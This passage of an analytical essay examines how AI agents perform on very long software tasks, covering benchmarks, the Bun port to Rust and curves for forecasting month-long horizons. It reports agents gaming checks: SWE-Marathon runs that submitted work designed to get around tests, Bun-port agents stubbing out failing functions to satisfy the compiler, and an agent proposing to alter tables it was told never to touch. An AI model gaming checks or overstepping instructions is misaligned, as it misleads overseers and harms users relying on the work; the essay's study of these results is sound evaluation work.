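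| Model | Tasks solved | Highest containment | Tasks above 50% | Solve rate on those tasks compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 98% | 25 | 9.6 points higher |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98% | 30 | 0.6 points lower |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14% | 0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98% | 24 | 5.3 points higher |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33% | 0 | – |

Some models clearly reproduce public code from memory, since they had no internet access. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61% of the tasks with hardly any overlap, so a model can do well without copying. The three models that copied most had similar solve rates on the tasks where they copied and on the rest. But with only 24 to 30 such tasks per model, sampling error alone is around ten percentage points, enough to hide a moderate benefit from copying. Ding and colleagues did not test Opus 4.7, the model that rebuilt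 gotree, and the versions just before and after it copied very different amounts.

Another way to reduce copying is to require a different programming language. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several languages, at a cost of $100 to $400 each. They therefore can't have repeated the original Go code every time, but they could have translated it from memory. When Yang and colleagues made agents use a different language from the original, the scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell, but those of all three GPT models rose by 4.2%. Many agents switched to Python, which may have suited them better, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

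### SWE-Marathon: weeks of work in ten hours

*SWE-Marathon*, another recent benchmark, includes more kinds of long software work and has much lower scores. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), who built it, estimate that its 20 tasks would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, or one to ten working weeks. In one task, the agent has to translate Kubernetes, a large system for running software on many computers, from Go to Rust. In others, it has to build a working copy of Slack or Excel, or train a small language model to reach a target score.

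Most tasks include visible checks that the agent can use as it works, but stricter hidden checks determine the result. Desai and colleagues explain that if all the tests were hidden, the instructions for such long tasks might have to be unrealistically detailed, because developers normally get feedback as they go. For some of the product copies, another AI agent also operates the finished program and judges its appearance and ease of use. This grading covers slightly more than exact output, but it is still automatic.

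Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of models and agent software five times on each task, for 1,300 runs in total. No combination solved more than 30%. They examined 526 failures on half of the tasks in detail:

| Main cause of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The submitted code did not work | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
| The agent tried to cheat | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 7.6% |
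| The agent checked its work poorly | 4.0% |

SWE-Marathon's time limits make its results hard to compare with MirrorCode's. Agents had between two and ten hours, depending on the task, and were not told the limit. The 14-hour gotree run would have exceeded the longest limit. SWE-Marathon therefore tests whether an agent can do weeks of human work within a working day, and an agent that fails might have succeeded with more time.

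More time would not have helped every run, though. Some agents got stuck repeating themselves, and one made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Runs by Anthropic's Claude Code passed 41.9% of the time with little repetition and 3.2% with the most. In some runs of another agent program, Terminus 2, the software had to summarise the agent's earlier work. None of the 71 scored runs where this happened succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Harder tasks tend to produce longer runs, so the summaries and repetition may result from difficulty rather than cause failure. To allow for this, Desai and colleagues compared runs of the same task. Those that used the most tokens succeeded 8.3% of the time, and those that used the fewest succeeded 11.3% of the time.

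Agents also had many opportunities to cheat, and in 10.2% of runs they submitted work clearly designed to get around the checks. The rate was 26% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.7. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 cases that the audit found, though an audit can't detect cheating that leaves no trace. An evaluator who used a single weaker test might have counted some of these runs as successes.

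### The port of Bun to Rust

The largest of the three examples is a real project to move Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of code in 11 days in May 2026. The work cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

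Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in a favourable account. But there is some outside evidence that the Rust version works. He says Claude Code has used it since June, and Willison (2026), a software developer, found an unreleased Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports this.

The port took 11 days, but no single agent worked on it for that long. Up to 64 instances of Claude ran at once in about 50 separate workflows. A typical workflow took one item from a list, such as a file to translate. One instance wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth fixed them. Each agent therefore needed to keep track of only a small part of the project at a time.

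Almost all the feedback was automatic. After the first translation, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through file by file. They then used Bun's existing test suite, which contains more than a million checks. The suite is written in a third language, TypeScript, so it needed no changes to test the Rust version. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

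Sumner was nevertheless heavily involved. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and read the resulting guide. For most of the 11 days he monitored the workflows, read their output and had Claude change the instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents working in the same folder undid each other's changes, so he barred them from using the commands responsible. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. Before he merged the new code, he also checked that the tests were not being skipped.

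These interventions took far less time than writing the code, but the project might have failed without them. When an agent filled in placeholders to satisfy the compiler instead of pursuing the project's goal, Sumner was the one who noticed. The port is strong evidence of what one expert can do with many agents, but much weaker evidence of what agents can do alone.

Users and developers later found 19 new faults that the test suite had missed, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that updated a list ran in test builds but was missing from the released version. Nineteen faults are few for a program of this size, but they show that even a million checks can miss errors that matter to users.

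### What made the greater length possible

MirrorCode, SWE-Marathon and the Bun port all involve far more work than METR's longest tasks. Most of the difference comes from a complete description of the goal and automatic feedback during the task.

| | MirrorCode (gotree) | SWE-Marathon | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated human time | 2–17 weeks | 40–400 hours | Three engineers for a year |
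| Agents' time | 14 hours | Limit of 2–10 hours | 11 days, up to 64 agents at once |
| What defines the goal | The original program, its documentation and example tests | Written instructions, often with existing software to match | The original source code |
| Feedback during the work | Visible tests of exact output | Visible checks in most tasks | Compiler errors, existing tests and AI reviewers |
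| Human help | None | None | One engineer for most of the 11 days |

All three consist of software or closely related technical work. None requires an agent to find out what several people want, or to respond when a client changes their mind. Epoch AI, METR and the SWE-Marathon team could make their tasks so long because they accepted these limits. Andon Labs has let agents run real businesses, which do involve changing conditions but have no comparable measure of success.

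The results show that agents can sometimes work at this scale. Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours and produced a near-perfect copy of gotree, so small mistakes do not inevitably accumulate until a long run fails. Agents can also be useful on codebases of half a million lines. A sceptic can still reasonably argue that they need a precise goal and frequent, reliable checks, and that they often fail even then.

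There is still no clear case of a single agent completing weeks of continuous work on its own. The gotree run was long only when measured by the time a human would need, and the 19-day run has no reported success. In the Bun port, new instances kept taking over small parts of the work while Sumner oversaw the whole project.

People can also get better at a task over weeks of work, but these tests don't measure whether models do. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests for this by having models play the same complex board game repeatedly. As of July 2026, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that the models learned from experience.

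## What can be inferred from hours to weeks

Without tests that follow an agent for weeks, forecasters have to extrapolate to make any claim about work that long. They can extend one model's results from short tasks to long ones to estimate how often that model would finish a month-long project today. They can also extend the growth in time horizons to future models to estimate when one will have a one-month horizon. These extrapolations depend on different assumptions, so one can be right while the other is wrong.

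### A constant chance of failure

The simplest way to extend one model's results to longer tasks uses the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. Toby Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that this rate is roughly constant for AI agents. Similarly, a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in the next minute however long it has lasted.

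Suppose a task has n steps of equal length, the agent gets each step right with probability q, and a single failure ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is q^n. A task twice as long has 2n steps, and q^(2n) is the square of q^n. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 50% of one-hour tasks completes 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. In general,

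p = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is again the human time for the task, and h is the 50% time horizon, which now works as a half-life.

Judging only by eye, Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one fitted value instead of two. It also explains why METR found almost the same doubling time for 50% and 80% horizons, because a new model with half the hazard rate has twice the horizon at every success rate. In the web version of the essay, Ord adds that this also holds if the hazard changes with task length, as long as each new model lowers it by the same factor at every length.

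The constant-hazard model fitted the 80% horizon less well. Under that model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32), but Kwa and colleagues found that it was between a sixth and a quarter.

### Evidence that the hazard rate falls

Hamilton (2026) tested the idea by fitting a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change with task length:

p = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

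If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. The hazard falls as tasks get longer if k is less than 1, and rises if k is more than 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but their k was no lower.

Ord accepted this result in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. His earlier formula had been too pessimistic about tasks longer than the 50% horizon and too optimistic about shorter ones.

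Ududec, in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a recorded talk, reaches a similar curve by starting from the individual steps. If πᵢ is the chance of doing step i well enough after doing all the earlier ones well enough, then

p = π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ = exp(−(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)), where sᵢ = −ln πᵢ

When every step is equally risky, the sum of the risks over n steps grows in proportion to n, and the hazard is constant. When later steps tend to be safer, the sum grows more slowly. If it grows like n^0.7, for example, the result is a Weibull curve with k = 0.7. Ududec's fitted version accounted for similarities between models that METR's formula missed, but some groups of tasks were still easier or harder together than it predicted.

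The hazard can fall across a set of tasks even if an agent doesn't become less likely to fail as it works on any one of them. Hamilton compared success rates on tasks of different lengths and did not track when individual runs went wrong. Ord had already pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. Its average success rate on four-hour tasks is 38%. A constant hazard would then predict 15% on eight-hour tasks, but the average is 25%, because nearly all the successes at that length are on the easy tasks.

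GPT-5's results suggest that its chance of success varies widely between tasks of similar length. If it had an independent 50% chance on each run of every task near its horizon, six runs of the same task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. In METR's tests, they did so on about two-thirds of the tasks. A model may therefore finish a month-long project mainly because the project suits it, rather than because it got through the first week.

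The two explanations lead to different advice about dividing work. *On Economics of ASI Agents*, a forum post, argues that splitting a long plan between several agents makes failure more likely, because each new agent starts at the highest hazard. For a model with a 16-hour horizon and a k of 0.70, a single agent would finish a 160-hour job 3% of the time, while ten agents each doing a tenth of it would all succeed 0.1% of the time. If the hazard is constant within each task, splitting the job makes no difference. Under either explanation, splitting can help a lot if each part can be checked reliably, because failed parts can be retried. Five independent attempts at each part would raise the chance of finishing all ten to 73%, although GPT-5's results suggest that repeated attempts are far from independent.

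Hamilton's k for people was only 0.37, which would mean that their success rate falls much more slowly on long tasks. This may be because people are better at correcting their own mistakes. But METR's human data combine people of different ability, and Ord notes that this could also make their hazard appear to fall.

### One model on a month-long task

The choice of curve matters most far beyond the horizon. Take again the model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, and give it a task of 167 hours. The constant-hazard curve can match only the 50% horizon, and it predicts

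0.5^(167/16) ≈ 0.07%

METR's logistic curve matches both horizons with β = 0.86. The odds of success are (16/167)^0.86, or about 0.13, which is a success rate of 12%. The Weibull curve matches both horizons with k = 0.70 and predicts

0.5^((167/16)^0.70) ≈ 3%

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 hours | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours (one week) | 18% | 27% | 31% |
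| 80 hours (two weeks) | 3% | 12% | 20% |
| 167 hours (one month) | 0.07% | 3% | 12% |

Both the Weibull and the logistic curve have a falling hazard, but the logistic one falls faster. Far beyond the horizon, the logistic hazard roughly halves with each doubling of task length, while the Weibull hazard falls by about 19%.

METR's data can't show which curve is right. The longest tasks in the January 2026 suite take people about 30 hours, and at that length the logistic curve predicts a 37% success rate and the Weibull curve 34%. The suite has only five tasks of 16 hours or more, far too few to detect a three-point difference. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven. Even 30 month-long tasks might not settle the question. The logistic curve predicts 3.5 successes on average and the Weibull curve 0.8, but if the logistic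 curve were right, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance of seeing at most one success.

The estimates are also sensitive to the curve's parameters. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, Hamilton's range for k gives success rates from 0.3% to 6% on the month-long task. In March 2026 METR reported that correcting a mistake in its fitting procedure had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would cut the Weibull estimate from 3% to about 1.5%.

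The ratio between the two horizons matters even more. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon. If the model in the example had that ratio, the logistic estimate would rise from 12% to 20% and the Weibull estimate from 3% to 11%. Being less dependable on short tasks makes the model look better on long ones because each curve has only two fitted values, so a change at one end affects the other. METR's January 2026 post describes the opposite case, in which improving on very long tasks can make a model's 80% horizon appear shorter. The post says a more flexible curve would be preferable, but METR doesn't have enough tasks to fit one.

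An independent reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, claims that the 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. It calculates success at each task length across tasks of varying difficulty, not for a typical task of that length. In a reply, a statistician who does some work with METR agreed with this approach.

### Very high reliability

A 50% or even 80% success rate is too low for many uses. METR's January post says that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% or more, because failures are costly and the results are hard to check.

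The curves give different estimates here too, even for short tasks. For the model with a 16-hour horizon, the 99% horizon is 14 minutes with a constant hazard, 4.6 minutes on the logistic curve and 2.4 minutes on the Weibull curve. The last two are fairly close because the example sets both curves to match at 80%. Ord reports a much larger gap when each curve is fitted separately to all of METR's data, with the Weibull 99% horizon only a twentieth of the logistic one. He slightly favours the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

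More data on easy tasks would help distinguish the curves, but Hamilton estimates that doing so where failures are extremely rare would require over 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Results on such short tasks might also be weak evidence of performance on long ones, which involve a different kind of work.

Models would reach high reliability on month-long tasks years after they reached a 50% success rate. If the curve kept its shape and horizons doubled every four months, the delay between a one-month 50% horizon and a one-month 99% horizon would be about 24 months under a constant hazard, 31 months on the logistic curve, and 35 months on the Weibull curve.

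### Why longer tasks are harder

Knowing why agents fail more often on longer tasks would help show whether any of these curves would hold for tasks that take weeks. A researcher who co-wrote METR's original study has suggested five explanations, each with different implications for longer work.

| Why longer tasks may be harder | What to expect at weeks |
|---|---|
| More steps give more chances for a random error | A smooth decline |
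| The goal is less precise, so the work needs more judgement | A sharper drop on work that no program can grade |
| The work needs more specialised knowledge | Results that depend on the subject more than the length |
| The run is longer than those the model trained on | A drop beyond the usual training length |
| The agent has to plan its use of time and resources | A drop where projects need several stages or a budget |

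Random errors are probably part of the explanation, but a fixed error rate per minute of human work can't be all of it. A fixed rate would produce a falling hazard only if tasks differed in difficulty, and it would not explain why horizons for computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

A program grades all of METR's tasks, so the need for judgement would affect them less than it affects ordinary work. A month-long task of the same kind might stay on the curve while a typical month-long project fell well below it. Specialised knowledge seems less likely to explain METR's results, because models already know a lot about the relevant fields.

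The length of training tasks could cause a real break in the curve. Agents may process tens of millions of tokens on a 16-hour task, probably far more than on most of the tasks they trained on. They may also make more mistakes once their record of the work contains earlier ones, so the hazard would rise during a run. But this break would move as developers trained models on longer tasks, so it would not be a permanent limit. Poor planning could also cause a break, since agents often misjudge how long their work takes or persist with a failing approach. Five-minute tasks hardly test the planning that a month-long project depends on.

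Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, used a benchmark called HORIZON to look for points where performance breaks down as tasks get longer. They lengthened tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots by adding steps or joining tasks, and measured length in subtasks, not human hours. Across more than 3,100 runs, success tended to hold up or decline gradually at first, then drop sharply. The drop came very early for web tasks and later for operating systems and databases, while robot tasks became much harder with almost any added length.

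A gradual decline followed by a sharp drop means the hazard is rising, which is the opposite of what Hamilton found. Both results could be right, because lengthening the same kind of task removes much of the variation between tasks, so any apparent fall in the hazard that comes from mixing easy and hard ones should largely disappear. But HORIZON's results come from different fields and mostly from weaker models, with GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in the main comparison. Its task lengths also can't be converted to hours, so they don't show where on METR's curve a drop might occur.

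Wang, Bai and colleagues also used a language model to classify the failures, and its labels closely matched a person's on 40 runs. Planning mistakes and forgotten information became more common as tasks got longer. In one example, a user told an agent never to touch the tables that held payment data. Much later, the agent proposed deleting an index on those tables, although the instruction was still in its context. An agent would be even more likely to overlook an instruction from the first day of a month-long project.

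The study concludes that better models alone are unlikely to solve these problems. Two models are weak evidence for that, especially since the time horizons METR measures have grown from two seconds to at least 16 hours with successive models. But the results are a good reason not to assume that performance declines smoothly as tasks lengthen from hours to weeks.

### When a model might reach a one-month horizon

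Extrapolating from today's models to later ones avoids some of these problems, because it requires only the 50% horizon of each new model. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to 167 hours and got a central estimate of mid-2029 for when models would reach that horizon.

The paper gives two ranges for this date, mid-2028 to mid-2031 in the introduction and mid-2028 to mid-2030 (an 80% confidence interval) in the discussion. The shorter range is better because it matches the two-year width in the paper's section on extrapolation. If the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, the date could be as early as late 2026 or 2027.

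The forecast assumes that the trend will continue and that the results hold for real software work. Its confidence interval reflects matters such as the small number of tasks and models, but not these two assumptions, which Kwa and colleagues say are the source of most of their uncertainty. Even if the forecast is right, it means a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks that need little outside context.

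Later results point to an earlier date. METR's May 2026 result for Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours, which is 3.4 doublings short of 167 hours. Models would reach 167 hours in mid-2027 if the doubling time is four months, and in spring 2028 if it is seven. The confidence interval for Mythos Preview covers 2.7 doublings, so uncertainty about the starting point alone can move the date by about 11 months with four-month doublings.

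The doubling time may also change. METR's January post says there is a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, because a fully general AI would have an infinite time horizon. The forecasting group AI Futures allows for this in its model with a value that sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. According to the METR author, changing that value can move the arrival of what AI Futures calls an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on what the value should be.

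The next table shows a simplified version of the effect, starting from a 16-hour horizon and a first doubling of four months.

| Time for each doubling | Time to a one-month horizon | Time to a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the one before | 12 months | 31 months |
| Always the same | 14 months | 56 months |
| 10% more than the one before | 15 months | 111 months |

In the top row, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The assumption has little effect on forecasts of a one-month horizon, which is only a few doublings away, but it largely determines any forecast of very long horizons.

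Past data don't show which assumption is right. The reanalysis that questioned METR's 80% horizons fitted four growth curves to the data, and all four fitted equally well. With simple exponential growth, it projected a 125-year horizon between June 2031 and October 2033. With accelerating growth, the range was July 2028 to March 2032.

### Short tests in place of long ones

An evaluator who can't run month-long tasks might instead test the abilities that such tasks require. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues tried this in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, using simple, automatically generated tests of abilities such as persistence and adaptability. A test of adaptability based on developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One test that took about ten steps correlated strongly with many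 that took hundreds.

These correlations are high, but they compare whole models. More capable models tend to do better on almost everything, so a short test can predict SWE-bench scores without measuring anything specific to long tasks. A stronger check would be whether the short test predicts which of two models with similar general ability does better on long tasks.

SWE-bench is also a poor substitute for tasks that take weeks, since many of its issues take people less than an hour. An evaluator would still need results from some month-long tasks to learn how scores on a short test relate to them. With those results, the method could reduce the number of expensive tests needed for each new model. Brown and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and their predictions of SWE-bench scores have large error bars.

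### Forecasts from the first hours of a run

Another option is to start a long run and use its early progress to predict the rest. ByteDance Seed (2026), in *EdgeBench*, tested this on 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, mathematics, professional work and games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. Agents worked for at least 12 hours and could submit their work for scoring many times. The average of their best scores so far followed a curve of the form

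S(t) = S_max/(1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the agent's running time, S_max is the score the curve approaches, and t_mid is the time at which the curve reaches half of S_max. The curve has the same shape as METR's logistic curve, except that it rises with running time instead of falling with task length.

ByteDance fitted the curve to the first 6.5 of 12 hours and used it to predict the average score for the rest. For all five models, the typical error was less than one point out of 100. This was not a very demanding test, though. Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 48.1 after six hours to 51.3 after 12, so a forecast of no further progress would have been off by only about three points.

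The longest runs lasted 72 hours and covered only 18 tasks and two models. The curve also matched these runs well, but ByteDance fitted it to the full 72 hours, so this does not show whether the first few hours could have predicted the third day. Four weeks of continuous running would be more than nine times as long as these runs.

The method works much better for averages than for single projects. In one task, an agent had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 in 12 hours, but only 27 of its 224 submissions improved the score by at least 0.1 points. The largest jump came in the fifth hour, after a period with little progress. A company can't predict whether its project will succeed from a curve that is smooth only when averaged across many tasks. *EdgeBench* also acknowledges that the formula can fail when tasks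 have strong bottlenecks.

Using the best score so far is a more serious problem for predicting sustained capability, because that score can't fall even if the agent later forgets its goal or damages its own work. A forecast based on it can show how soon progress will slow, but not whether the agent will break down in the second week. The frequent scores also give agents more feedback than most month-long projects would.

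Still, the study gives some evidence that agents benefit from working longer on the same task. ByteDance gave Opus 4.8 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour attempts. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, compared with 36.1 for the best of the separate attempts. The agent kept its files and feedback throughout each continuous run, so the higher score may come from building on finished work as much as from getting better at the task.
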